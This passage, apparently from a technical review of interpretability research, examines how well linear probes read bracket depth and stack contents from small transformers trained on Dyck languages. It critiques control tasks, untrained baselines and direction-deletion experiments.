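The shifted strings differ from those used to fit the probe, but they resemthe transformer's own training data, which had strings of up to 512 tokens, averaging 147, and depths of up to 10. On both shifted sets, the transformer still predicts at least 99.4% of closers correctly when the matching opener is ten or more tokens back. The probe's low scores therefore show that the direction fitted on easy strings doesn't carry over to harder ones. The network may still represent depth in the harder strings, and a new probe fitted on deep strings might read it well.

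*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (Takashiro, Koyama et al., 2026) avoids this ambiguity in a test of stack contents by refitting the probe on deeper strings with the network frozen.

*Refit the Probe* tests the opposite case, where the strings are unfamiliar to the network itself. After training on 40-token strings, the transformer's own depth output is only 37.4% accurate on 120-token strings. Accuracy probably drops sharply after position 40. Because of the causal mask, the network processes the first 40 positions just as it would in a shorter string. If it gets nearly all of them right, they contribute about 33 of the 37 percentage points, and accuracy on the other 80 positions is about 6%.

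The same architecture's result on another task supports this interpretation. On the task of reporting whether a binary string has contained an odd number of ones so far, its accuracy at length 120 is 66.6%. This is close to the 66.7% expected from answering the first 40 positions correctly and guessing at random on the remaining 80.

The position code may contribute to the failure, since the network learns a separate vector for each position and never trains the ones after 40. With either of two alternative position codes, the transformer still scores below the recurrent networks, the best of which reaches 61.6%. The number of bracket types makes little difference, as accuracy stays near 37% with three or four types. The output layer acts as a depth probe fitted on short strings, so the failure could come from that layer or from the vectors it reads. Fitting a new probe on the long strings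 would again distinguish these two causes.

### Why the scores differ so much

The choice of metric explains only part of the difference. If the ridge probe's errors on ordinary strings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.77 levels, rounding each prediction to the nearest whole number would give the right depth about 48% of the time, far below the 99% from the depth-trained networks.

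Some of the remaining difference could come from using regression in one case and classification in the other. For example, a network could store three equally common depths, 0, 1 and 2, at the points 0, 2 and 1 on a line. A linear classifier can separate them perfectly because each depth has its own stretch of the line. A linear regression can only predict depths that steadily rise or fall along the line, so its correlation is 0.5 and its R² only 0.25. None of the hand-built transformers scrambles depth this way, but a trained network that only needs to tell depths apart might. A logistic regression on the vectors from Sharma and colleagues would show how much this matters.

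The training target is probably a bigger factor. Training on depth penalizes every one-level error, while next-token training penalizes a depth error only if the network fails to recognize an empty or full stack or the error leads it to the wrong opener. The next-token networks also have to represent 20 or more bracket types in vectors half as wide. No experiment so far isolates the target's effect on how accurately depth can be read. That would require two otherwise identical networks, one trained on depth and the other on next tokens.

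Running the ridge probe one layer earlier would be a better test of depth lookup, which no longer needs the depth by the end of the second and last layer, where the probe reads now. A high score there would mean that the network computes depth accurately and then loses some of it, while a low score would suggest that it finds the right opening bracket without an exact linear code for depth.

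## Does a good depth probe show that training put depth there?

Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets, which *Refit the Probe* confirms at 17,844 positions without an error. Depth is therefore easy to read from any vector that contains the token counts, and a transformer with random weights already comes close to producing those counts.

### How an untrained network counts brackets

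Before training, an attention head's weights are small random numbers, so the scores it computes between positions are close to zero. Softmax turns these nearly equal scores into nearly equal attention weights. For example, if every score lies between −0.1 and 0.1, no position gets more than about 1.22 times the weight of another. The head at position t therefore roughly averages over the first t tokens.

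Write e_a for the initial vector of token type a, n_a for the number of times that token has occurred so far, and V for the matrix that the head applies to each vector before averaging. Leaving the position code aside, the head's output is approximately

(1/t) Σ_a n_a V e_a.

This is a mixture of 2k fixed vectors, one for each opener and closer, in proportion to the token counts. Random vectors are almost always linearly independent if the space has at least 2k dimensions. Some direction w therefore gives w·V e_a = 1 for every opener and −1 for every closer, and a probe that uses w reads

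(openers − closers) / t = depth / t.

Depth lookup computes the same fraction in its first attention layer, but here it comes without any training.

A linear probe can't multiply this fraction by the position to get depth, but it can approximate the product. Let f be the fraction, and let f̄ and t̄ be the average fraction and the average position. Then

f·t = t̄·f + f̄·t − f̄·t̄ + (f − f̄)(t − t̄).

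If the vector also encodes position, the probe can compute every term except the last, because the first three are linear in f and t. In the example prefix `( [ ] { ( )`, the fraction alone explains less than 1% of the variation in depth, while the best linear combination of fraction and position explains 78%. Fitting two inputs to only six points inflates the second figure, but the example shows how much a little information about position can help.

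The untrained feed-forward layers also help. Each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to a random mixture of its inputs, including the fraction and the position. A weighted sum of many such units can approximate the product more closely than a straight line can, and wider networks provide more units.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trains only the input and output embeddings of randomly initialised transformers and leaves everything between them fixed. These networks learn several algorithmic tasks, including checking whether parentheses balance. A linear probe on an untrained network has less freedom than this method, since it fits only the output side.

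Training can leave the rough averaging in place. In the depth-trained transformers from *Refit the Probe*, all four heads in the first layer still spread their attention almost evenly over the prefix, with some preference for recent tokens. Each puts about 22% of its attention on brackets that are still open, and the heads differ by only about 0.3 percentage points. The feed-forward layer then extracts depth from these averages. In these networks, training seems to have mainly improved that extraction.

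### Depth before training in Pythia-1B

The most direct evidence comes from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, which probes the pretrained language model Pythia-1B. The model has 154 released checkpoints, including one from before training. One linear probe on layer 2 of 16 (counting from zero) predicts depth, and another on the same layer predicts the distance back to the most recent unmatched opener.

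| Quantity | Bracket types | R² before training | R² at step 2,000 | R² at the end (step 143,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 | 0.864 | – | – |
| Distance to the last unmatched opener | 2 | 0.034 | 0.558 | 0.684 |
| Distance to the last unmatched opener | 4 | 0.226 | 0.637 | 0.589 |

The strings with two bracket types have a depth limit of 10, and the sampler opens a bracket with probability 0.45 whenever opening and closing are both allowed. These settings give depth a standard deviation of about 2.7 levels, so an R² of 0.864 means the probe is typically off by about one level. Because R² can't exceed 1, training could add at most 0.136 to the depth score in this layer. Training added 0.650 to the distance score on the same kind of strings.

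Bracket counts don't determine the distance to the last unmatched opener, because that distance depends on the order of the brackets. The prefixes `( ( ) ( )` and `( ) ( ( )` both contain three openers and two closers, and both end in a closer at depth 1. But the last unmatched opener is four tokens back in the first prefix and two tokens back in the second. A uniform average over the tokens is the same for both prefixes, so uniform averaging alone can't distinguish them. The contrast is weaker with four bracket types, where the distance score starts higher and falls somewhat after step 2,000, but most of the final score is still gained during training.

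Only one of the five trained next-token networks that Sharma and colleagues probed has a higher R² for depth than untrained Pythia-1B. The comparison isn't fair, because Pythia's vectors contain 2,048 numbers and the probed networks' vectors contain 64, and the strings also differ. An untrained copy of their own network might give a much lower score. But without testing that copy, we can't credit an R² of 0.44 to training.

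### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, address the further worry that a flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the vectors. They predict the part of speech of English words from the vectors of ELMo, a pretrained recurrent language model. For the control task, they give each distinct word a random tag and use it in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. The tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

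| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

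This recipe doesn't work for brackets. Dyck-2 has only four tokens, and the residual stream normally identifies the current one. A linear probe could learn any assignment of labels to the four tokens, so control accuracy would be close to 100% and even a perfect depth probe would have selectivity near zero.

A milder version of this problem occurs in English. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scores 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggest the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the vectors contain no information about the control task's random labels. A vector that identifies a word does contain such information, because each word has a fixed label. Control accuracy therefore depends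 on the vectors as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the same linear probe scores 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer but 65.2% with the second.

### Shuffled depths

Bracket studies randomise the labels without tying them to tokens. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had already used this kind of control to probe language models for geographical knowledge, averaging over ten random permutations of the target values. Tiwari and colleagues keep the vectors from their bracket networks and randomise the depths. Singh trains the control probe on randomised depths and scores it against the true depths of the validation strings. The selectivities given earlier, from 48.8% for Dyck-1 to 85.8% for one bracket type in Shuffle-6, come from comparing linear probes with controls of this kind.

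These figures probably overstate how far the probes beat a simple guess. A selectivity of 85.8% means the control probe scored at most 14.2%, since the real probe can't exceed 100%. A 50-token string has the highest average depth when all 25 openers come first. That average is 12.5 over all bracket types, or about 2.1 per type in Shuffle-6 if the types are equally common. Even if depths were spread as evenly as this average allows, always guessing the most common depth would be right about 19% of the time, and more often for typical strings, which are shallower. The control probe therefore did worse than a constant guess, perhaps because the randomisation changed how often each depth occurs. Comparing the real probe with the constant guess would give a smaller gap.

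Tiwari and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the probe isn't memorising. Testing on held-out strings already guards against most memorisation, because memorised labels rarely help with new vectors, except on short prefixes. With a causal mask, the vector at a position depends only on the prefix, and Dyck-1 has just 252 possible prefixes of ten tokens. The 8,000 training strings probably contain most of them, so many early vectors in the validation strings are exact copies of training vectors. A linear probe on 64 numbers has little capacity to memorise hundreds of prefixes, but a six-layer probe has much more. Shuffling each label separately would not detect this kind of memorisation, because copies of the same prefix would get different labels. A control closer to the original control task would give each distinct prefix one fixed random depth.

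*Refit the Probe* uses a stricter shuffle. Each string keeps its vectors but receives the complete depth sequence of another string, so every label stays at its original position. Position partly predicts depth, because each token changes depth by one, making it even after an even number of tokens and odd after an odd number, and because balanced strings are shallow near both ends. A control probe can still learn these patterns after this shuffle, but not after one that moves labels between positions.

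Over ten shuffles and three training runs, the control probes' average accuracy is between 24.15% and 24.32%, depending on the architecture and layer. The best guess from position alone is right 24.23% of the time, while the real probes reach 100%. Position and the frequency of each depth therefore don't explain about 76 points of the real probes' accuracy.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar shuffle within each position for probes on language models. A second control gives all vectors at the same position one random label. For brackets, this control would measure how easily a probe can map positions to depths.

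### Why high selectivity doesn't point to training

Shuffling the depth labels can't show whether the depth information came from training. It breaks the link between vectors and depths, but that link also exists in an untrained network. A ridge probe fitted to shuffled depths can do little better than predict the average depth, so its R² on new strings is about zero. The probe on untrained Pythia-1B, with an R² of 0.864, would easily pass this control.

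For regression, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* reports 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the control probe's error. If the errors are squared and the control predicts the average, this equals R². A shuffled-label control can therefore add little information beyond a depth probe's R².

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the usual reading that high selectivity means the representation encodes the property. That reading is correct for depth in untrained Pythia-1B, where the encoding did not come from training.

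Neither Tiwari and colleagues nor Singh reports a probe on an untrained copy of their network, and such a copy might do well on Shuffle-k. Uniform averaging gives depth divided by position for each bracket type. At every position, this fraction is zero exactly when the depth is zero, so a linear probe can separate zero from non-zero depths without any multiplication. In Shuffle-6, as explained earlier, that distinction alone gives the right depth in a large share of cases.

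Some probing studies already include both checks. *Inside the Loop* (2026), which probes transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly, reports selectivity against shuffled labels and uses an untrained model as a control.

### A network with a known program

Tiwari and colleagues also probe a network that is certain to track bracket balance. They take a Dyck-1 program that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav wrote in RASP, a programming language for the operations that a transformer can perform, and use a compiler called Tracr to turn it into transformer weights. At each position, the network outputs one of three answers: the prefix is balanced, it is legal but has open brackets, or it is illegal. They run their usual bracket strings through this network, and classification and regression probes fitted for depth both succeed.

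Probing the compiled network is a positive control. If the probes had failed there, the fault would probably have been in the labels, the extraction of the vectors or the fitting, and a failure on a trained network would have meant little. Their success makes such faults less likely. The test is easy, though, because a compiled network stores its program's variables without the other information that a trained network has to fit into the same vectors.

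The check also can't detect false positives, because the probes are supposed to succeed on this network. Detecting them would require a negative control, such as a network compiled from a program that never compares openers with closers. A depth probe should do no better on that network than the information in the program allows. Even a full set of compiled networks couldn't replace the untrained one, because compiled weights lack the random mixing that makes depth readable without training.

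### The baselines that a depth claim needs

Each baseline below gives the predictor less than the trained network's vectors, so that a higher score excludes a particular explanation.

| Baseline | What it uses | What it can achieve for depth |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Nothing, as it always gives the most common depth | Scores well if most positions are equally shallow |
| Position only | The number of tokens so far | 24.2% on 40-token Dyck-2 strings with a depth limit of 10 |
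| Current token only | The last bracket | Excludes depth 0 after an opener and the depth limit after a closer |
| Bag of counts | How often each token has occurred | Exact depth, by subtraction |
| Untrained network | Vectors from the same architecture with random weights | R² of 0.864 in layer 2 of Pythia-1B |

No probe can beat the bag of counts on depth, so even a perfect depth score is no evidence that a network tracks the order of brackets. A probe could beat the counts on other quantities, such as the type of the top open bracket. *Refit the Probe* finds a set of positions where a bag of counts predicts this type with only about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

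The untrained network is the only baseline in the table that addresses the effect of training. It should have the same architecture as the trained network, with the same kind of probe fitted at the same layer on the same strings. Several random initialisations would be better than one, because the initial weights affect how evenly attention is spread. Hewitt and Liang cite Zhang and Bowman's finding that limiting the data used to fit the probe helps to distinguish trained networks from random ones. An untrained network may encode depth only through small differences in many numbers, and a probe needs more examples to find these than to find one clear direction.

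If a probe scored clearly higher on the trained network than on the untrained one, that would show that training made depth easier to read, though possibly as a by-product of learning something else. Equal scores would be harder to interpret, because training could have replaced the rough average with a different calculation that a probe reads equally well. The best candidate for a clear gap is the 99.2% accuracy after the first layer of the depth-trained transformers, because uniform averaging gives only depth divided by position and these networks' vectors have just 128 numbers. However, these networks were first probed after 195 training steps, so the comparison still needs a probe at step zero.

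## Can the top open bracket and the rest of the stack be read?

Unlike depth, the top open bracket depends on the order of the brackets as well as their number. The prefixes `( [` and `[ (` contain the same tokens, but the next closing bracket must be `]` after the first and `)` after the second.

Sharma and colleagues fit a logistic regression to predict the top open bracket from the last layer of their two-layer networks. Its accuracy is 1.000 on Dyck-(20, 10) and on the longer and deeper strings where their depth probe did badly, and 0.9999 on each of the four harder languages. Almost any network that has learned the task would produce similar scores.

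### Why a perfect score is easy to reach

Half the tokens in a balanced string are openers, after which a probe only has to copy the current token. Some closers leave the stack empty, so there is no top bracket to name there. Openers therefore make up a share s of at least one half of the positions that have a top open bracket. A probe that copies after openers and guesses among the k types after closers has an expected accuracy of

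s + (1 − s)/k ≥ 1/2 + 1/(2k).

That is at least 75% for Dyck-2 and 52.5% for Dyck-(20, 10). Many closers are easy too. In `( [ ]`, the closer exposes a bracket that opened only two tokens earlier, so a probe could succeed even if the vector held only the last three tokens.

With 20 bracket types, copying alone can't explain a perfect score. The choice of layer can, because the readout matrix is already a linear classifier for the legal closer, as explained earlier. Its margin follows from the network's probabilities. If h is the final vector and closer c has the score u_c·h + b_c, then for any two closers,

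ln(p(c) / p(c′)) = (u_c − u_c′)·h + b_c − b_c′.

Suppose the network gives the legal closer a probability of 0.5 and every illegal closer at most 0.001. The legal closer's score is then at least ln 500, or about 6.2, higher than any illegal closer's, so the readout separates the types by a wide margin. It has to do this after every prefix with an open bracket, even when an opener comes next, because the prefix doesn't reveal whether the sampler will open or close.

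The argument fits this probe closely. Sharma and colleagues normalise the vectors at the end of each block and fit the probe to the final block's output, so the readout matrix should apply directly to the vectors the probe reads. Logistic regression only has to find weights about as good as those the network already has. Since the networks predict between 98.2% and 100% of long-distance closing brackets correctly, we learn little more from a probe accuracy of 1.000. The same is true for the longer and deeper strings, on which the networks also predict well.

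Two further checks don't change this. Sharma and colleagues break the accuracy down by position and find that it is close to 100% until the end of the string, where it drops to 97.1%. Copying helps least there because balanced strings end in closers. The researchers also replace an opener with one of another type, and the probe always predicts the new type at the replaced bracket. But that bracket is the current token, so copying it would give the same result.

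In the final layer, the probe identifies the top open bracket perfectly, while the depth probe's predictions have a correlation of only 0.67 with the true depth. The vectors there clearly encode what the readout needs, but only roughly encode depth, which it mostly doesn't need.

### A test without the shortcuts

In a much harder test, described in an appendix, *Refit the Probe* trains four-layer transformers on the same Dyck-2 strings with different targets. One group learns to output the type of the top open bracket, and another learns to output the current depth. The paper then uses the same probe to look for the top open bracket's type in both groups.

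The test scores only closing brackets that leave a bracket opened at least eight tokens earlier at the top of the stack. At these positions, a probe given only the current token is right 49.6% of the time and one given only the position is right 49.9% of the time, both at chance for two bracket types.

Token counts still give 75.5% accuracy, because openers minus closers of each type gives the number of brackets of that type still open. If *a* round brackets and *b* square brackets are open, and the sampler draws types independently, the top one is round with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). At depth 1, the counts determine the answer. At depth 2, they determine it when both open brackets have the same type, which happens half the time. Otherwise a guess is right half the time, so the expected accuracy at depth 2 is 75%.

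To remove this shortcut, the paper matches examples that have different answers but the same token counts and the same last four tokens. The following two prefixes would qualify:

- `( [ ( ) ( ) ( ) ( )`
- `[ ( ( ) ( ) ( ) ( )`

Both prefixes have five `(`, four `)` and one `[`, and both end in `( ) ( )`. After the last closer, the top open bracket is the one at position 2, which is square in the first prefix and round in the second. A predictor that uses only the counts and the last four tokens must give both prefixes the same answer, so its accuracy is 50% by construction. The prefixes also match in depth and position, so knowing either wouldn't help.

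The table gives the probe's accuracy on these matched examples, averaged over four training runs. "Binary depth" is the depth target with two classes.

| Training target | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of top open bracket, at the scored closers | 53.0% | 72.8% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Next legal closer, wherever the stack is non-empty | 53.2% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
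| Exact depth | 49.8% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Binary depth | 50.0% | 54.7% | 56.0% | 57.2% |

The last-layer argument also applies to the 100% scores after layer 4, since those networks have to output the type. The third layer allows a fairer comparison, and there the first and third rows differ by about 42 percentage points. The 96.1% average has a standard deviation of 5.8 points across runs, which one run near 87% and three near 99% would produce. Even a run at 87% would score far above the networks trained on depth.

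The number of output classes doesn't explain the gap. Exact depth has eleven classes and bracket type has two, but binary depth also has two. In networks trained on binary depth, a probe on the third layer predicts bracket type with only 56.0% accuracy.

The depth-trained networks might also have stored the type in a form that a linear probe can't read, but a probe with one hidden layer gives no sign of this. In the third layer, it reaches 52.5% on networks trained on binary depth, below the linear probe's 56.0%. It has enough capacity to read the type where it is clearly present, since it reaches 96.9% on networks trained to output the type, slightly above the linear probe. A different nonlinear probe could still find something in the depth-trained networks.

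The type is therefore readable in the middle of the network, at positions where copying, counting and looking at the last few tokens all fail. In both depth lookup and slot counting, a probe can first read the top open bracket after a closer at the second layer. The networks trained on the next legal closer show the same pattern, with probe accuracy rising from 53.2% after the first layer to 98.9% after the second. This result fits both designs equally well, so it doesn't favor either.

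### How much the training target matters

The networks in this comparison have the same architecture and receive the same strings, so the target must determine whether the type can be read. The positions of the labels also matter. The probe's accuracy after layer 2 is 72.8% when the network receives labels only at the scored closers, and 98.9% when it has to predict the next legal closer wherever the stack is non-empty.

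The number of labels doesn't seem to be the reason. *Refit the Probe* labels between 2% and 100% of positions, chosen at random, and accuracy after layer 2 stays between 96.1% and 98.8%. Labels at a random 2% of positions work better than the far more numerous labels at all the scored closers. Randomly chosen positions include easy cases, such as those right after an opener, which may help the network learn the rule before it has to apply it over long distances. The paper's explanation that the choice of positions matters more than their number came after the results, so it still needs a separate test.

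Next-token training is most like the second row of the table, because the network must be able to predict the legal closing bracket after every prefix with an open bracket. We should therefore expect the type of the top bracket to be readable before the last layer in next-token networks that have more layers than they need to look it up. The two-layer networks that Sharma and colleagues train may have no extra layers, because the lookup takes two layers in the hand-built designs.

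The depth-trained networks are slightly above chance. For binary depth, the accuracy after layer 3 is 56.0% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so a slight trace of bracket order survives. It could come from the random initial weights, since attention that isn't perfectly uniform weights some positions more than others. Probing an untrained copy on the matched examples would show how large a trace the initial weights produce. The trace might be larger before training, if learning to output depth removes some of it.

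In a related experiment, *Refit the Probe* sorts four bracket types into two groups and tests how much detail networks keep when trained on the coarser target. Probes recover the group perfectly from networks trained on the four types, because the type determines the group. From networks trained only on the group, they recover the exact type with up to 59.1% accuracy, compared with a chance level of 25.1%. The paper concludes that training on the coarse target preserves much of the finer distinction.

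That conclusion seems too strong, because chance is the wrong comparison. If the four types are equally common, a probe that knows the group and guesses within it is right 50% of the time, however the types are split into two groups. With two types in each group, every guess has a one in two chance. With one type in one group and three in the other, the probe is always right about the first type and right a third of the time about the others, which also averages to 50%. So only about 9 points of the 59.1% reflect detail that the target didn't require. The paper had predicted an accuracy of at most 30%, but a probe could exceed that on any network whose vectors revealed the group.

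In these small networks, the target mostly determines which stack information a probe can read, and only modest traces of other information remain. This doesn't seem to hold for large pretrained models. *Refit the Probe* repeats the comparison between the type and depth targets with models of 1.4 billion parameters, and the difference disappears when the models are compared at equal task accuracy, possibly because pretraining had already made bracket types readable and the new target had less influence.

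### The entries below the top

No published study seems to have trained a transformer to predict the next token of Dyck-k strings, frozen it, and then probed it for the complete stack. There is therefore little evidence about whether deeper stack entries can be read from small transformers.

The closest experiment, also in *Refit the Probe*, trains networks to output the type of the bracket just below the top in Dyck-2. It rescales the probe's accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, then summarises it across the layers in a single score, which is 0.65 for the transformer. For comparison, a simple average of the rescaled accuracies in the table above is 0.61 for the first row and 0.76 for the second, although the scored positions may differ. The bracket below the top therefore doesn't look much harder to compute than the top one. The paper's prediction that both the transformer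 and Mamba would reach 0.60 failed because Mamba scored 0.59.

This result shows only that a transformer can make the second entry readable when the training target requires it. It leaves open whether a network trained to predict the next token stores that entry without being required to. Knowing this would distinguish slot counting from depth lookup.

Testing a next-token network for the bracket below the top one would also require stricter controls than testing for the top bracket. In the stack `( [`, one round and one square bracket are open, and the top one is square, so the one below must be round. A linear probe can get this answer by subtraction if the vector contains the top bracket's type and the number of open brackets of each type. With two bracket types, this shortcut is always right at depth 2, right 75% of the time at depths 3 and 4, and right about 69% of the time at depth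 5.

A trained network might well contain those counts, at least approximately, because broad attention over the prefix produces them divided by the position. A probe could therefore read the second entry with accuracy well above chance even if the network only looks up the top bracket and stores no stack. To rule this out, the matched examples would also need the same top bracket, as in the stacks `( [ (` and `[ ( (`, which have the same counts but differ in the second entry.

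Bhattamishra and colleagues read ten stack entries from an LSTM. They trained ten linear classifiers, one for each entry, together with the network instead of freezing it first, so the training itself could have pushed the network to store the stack. The classifiers worked on strings of up to 150 tokens after training on strings of at most 50. Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network has to carry the deeper entries forward, so success with an LSTM is weak evidence about what a transformer stores.

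Several other studies use the word "stack" or work with Dyck strings without testing stack contents. The stacks that Tiwari et al. and Singh probe in Shuffle-k are counters, which hold the same values after `( [` and `[ (`. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, scatter Dyck-1 strings among filler tokens, but Dyck-1 has only one bracket type, so the depth determines the whole stack.

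Another approach is to look for structure without choosing a target in advance. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) train two-layer transformers to predict the next token in Dyck-2, then fit sparse autoencoders to the output of the first layer. More than 99% of the strings the transformers generate are valid. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct vectors using only a few active units, in the hope that each unit corresponds to something interpretable.

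Menon and colleagues find one unit that is active only above a certain depth, for example above 11 when the mean depth is 8.3. Other units take related values at an opener and its matching closer, usually at low depths. This could mean that the network remembers individual brackets, but a unit that responds only to depth would show the same pattern, because an opener that raises the depth from 2 to 3 has a matching closer that lowers it from 3 to 2. Menon and colleagues interpret these units as signs of a counter.

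Neither kind of unit identifies the type of an open bracket, but this is weak evidence that the types are missing from the transformer's vectors. When Menon and colleagues replace those vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions, only about half of the generated strings are valid, even with the setup that performs best on average. The autoencoders therefore lose information that the transformer needs, which could include the types of open brackets.

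There is a theoretical reason to expect deeper entries to be readable. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trains transformers on sequences from Mess3, a small random process with three hidden states. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer who sees only the tokens would assign to each hidden state. A linear projection of the transformer's final vectors closely reproduces the probabilities. In the Dyck samplers described earlier, the hidden state is the stack, and the prefix determines it completely. A transformer that always represented its belief state would therefore represent every stack entry.

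However, in Mess3 the next-token probabilities already determine the belief state, so accurate next-token prediction alone could explain the result. That explanation wouldn't work for Dyck-(k, D), where many stacks share the same next-token probabilities.

The comparison of training targets suggests the opposite, because networks trained on depth kept very little information about bracket types. But this analogy is also imperfect, since the depth task never uses bracket types, whereas a next-token network will need the deeper stack entries later in the string. Pretrained models provide some evidence that transformers can retain these entries. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* decodes the bottom four stack slots in Pythia-1B with accuracies from 79% down to 50%, but that model was trained on widely varied text, not just brackets.

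## Does deleting the decoded depth change what the model predicts?

Two experiments from 2026 seem to give opposite results, but neither is safe evidence of whether a network uses depth, because both appear to edit the vectors only after the last attention layer has run. Sharma and colleagues delete the depth direction from networks trained on Dyck-(k, D), and the networks still match distant brackets as well as before, which suggests that depth is readable but unused. Singh deletes one depth direction from networks trained on Shuffle-k, and the share of strings the networks get entirely right falls to nearly zero, which suggests that they can't work without it.

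### The two deletions

Both experiments use the same formula. If h is the vector at some position and w is a direction of length 1, the edited vector is

h′ = h − α(w·h)w.

The product w·h measures how far h extends along w. With α = 1, the edit removes the component of h along w and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. For example, if w = (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) with α = 1 and (1.5, 4) with α = 0.5. To delete several perpendicular directions, the experimenter subtracts the component along each one. The rank of the deletion is the number of directions deleted.

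Sharma and colleagues' depth probe has a single weight vector, which gives w. Singh's probe has one for each depth, so Singh deletes the direction of the weight matrix's top singular vector, along which a step of fixed length changes the class scores most.

| | Dyck-(k, D) experiment | Shuffle-k experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 layers, 1 attention head | 1 layer, 4 attention heads |
| Deleted | Depth direction, or 2 to 64 directions from the distance probe | One direction from the depth classifier |
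| Site | Output of the last layer | Output of the only layer |
| Metric | Share of closers predicted correctly when the opener is at least 10 tokens back | Share of strings with the correct set of legal tokens at every position |
| Result | No loss for depth, and 0.000 for two distance directions | Accuracy near zero |
| Random baseline | Two random directions cost 0.197 | One random direction costs nothing |

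### Why whole-string accuracy collapses in Shuffle-k

Singh passes the edited vector directly to the output layer, which gives each closer a score u·h + b and predicts that it is legal if the score is above zero. A closer in Shuffle-k is legal exactly when its type's depth is above zero, so at this point in the network, whether the depth is zero is the same information as whether the closer is legal. Deleting that information should therefore change the output.

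A very simple network would show the same collapse. Suppose one coordinate x of the final vector is 0 when no round bracket is open and 1 when one or more are open, and the output layer scores `)` as 4x − 2. The score is −2 at depth zero and 2 otherwise, so every prediction is correct. A depth probe would find x, because x holds the only depth information in the vector. Deleting x makes the score −2 everywhere, so the network treats `)` as illegal at every position. Every string with a round bracket has at least one position where `)` is legal, so the network now gets every such string wrong.

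This network stores one yes-or-no value for each bracket type and can't distinguish depth 2 from depth 3. The collapse therefore shows that the output layer depends on whether each depth is zero, as it must, but gives no evidence that the network uses exact depth.

The metric also makes the drop in accuracy look larger than it is at any one position, because a single wrong position makes the whole string wrong. If errors were independent and the network were right at 90% of positions, it would get only about 6% of 26-token strings entirely right (0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.06). Singh makes this point too, and accuracy per position falls much less than accuracy per string.

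The random baseline rules out that deleting any direction would cause the same damage. But the comparison is lenient, because a random direction in 64 dimensions carries on average only 1/64 of a vector's squared length, and the probe's direction may carry far more. The formula also sets the component along w to zero instead of to its average. If that component were 10 at depth 0 and 12 at depth 1, the edit would remove the difference between the depths but would also shift every vector by at least 10. Replacing the component with its average would remove the same information and shift the vectors less.

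Singh takes the sharp collapse as a sign that the network has no other encoding of depth to compensate. But the network could have a second copy of the depth in a direction that the output layer's fixed weights ignore. That copy couldn't prevent the collapse, even if a new probe could read it perfectly.

### Why bracket matching survives in Dyck-(k, D)

Sharma and colleagues fit their probes to the output of the last layer and take the random comparison directions from "the same layer". This implies that they delete depth there too, after the second and last attention layer. The only remaining step is the readout, which gives closer c the score u_c·h + b_c. Deleting w changes the difference between the scores of two closers by

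−α(w·h)(u_c − u_c′)·w.

Deleting the component along w does not change the difference between the two closing brackets' logits if their readout rows have the same component along w. Nothing in training favors a difference between those components, because depth alone does not help predict the type of the next closer when the types are drawn independently. We should therefore expect deletion at this site to have little effect on bracket matching, even if an earlier layer used depth.

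The hand-built network by Yao and colleagues is a good test case because its second attention layer needs depth to find the top open bracket. Deleting any depth information left at the end of the network would not change its predictions, but deleting it one layer earlier would stop the network from finding that bracket. Sharma and colleagues conclude that their network "encodes depth but does not use it for prediction", but their test would give the same result on a network that depends entirely on depth.

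The readout still needs information about whether the stack is empty or full, but the accuracy metric covers only distant closers, so it would largely miss errors in detecting either state. A better metric for this site would be the probability that the network assigns to ending the string or to opening another bracket, measured separately at each depth.

Another of their deletions works as a check on the method. They also remove from the residual stream the direction their classifier uses for the type of the top open bracket, and accuracy falls much less than when they block attention to that bracket. They interpret this as evidence that the network uses the type in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. That can't be right for the last layer's output, which is the readout's only source for the type. The small drop in accuracy means the deletion left most of the type information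 in place.

A linear classifier can use up to 19 independent directions to separate 20 bracket types, but one direction can be enough for two types. In the four-layer Dyck-2 transformers trained to output the next legal closer, deleting one probe direction at the most sensitive layer removes about 95% of the network's accuracy above chance.

Vision transformers trained to count objects show a similar mismatch between layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports that in the middle layers, the vectors for the objects' image patches strongly affect the output, although a probe reads the count from them poorly. In the final layer, a probe reads the count from them well, but they no longer affect the output.

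### Deleting the distance subspace

The distance probe maps each vector to 32 numbers, so it supplies up to 32 directions. Sharma and colleagues delete varying numbers of these directions from their network with 64-dimensional vectors and compare the resulting loss with the loss after deleting random subspaces of the same rank.

| Directions deleted | Loss from distance subspace | Loss from random subspace |
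|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.197 ± 0.169 |
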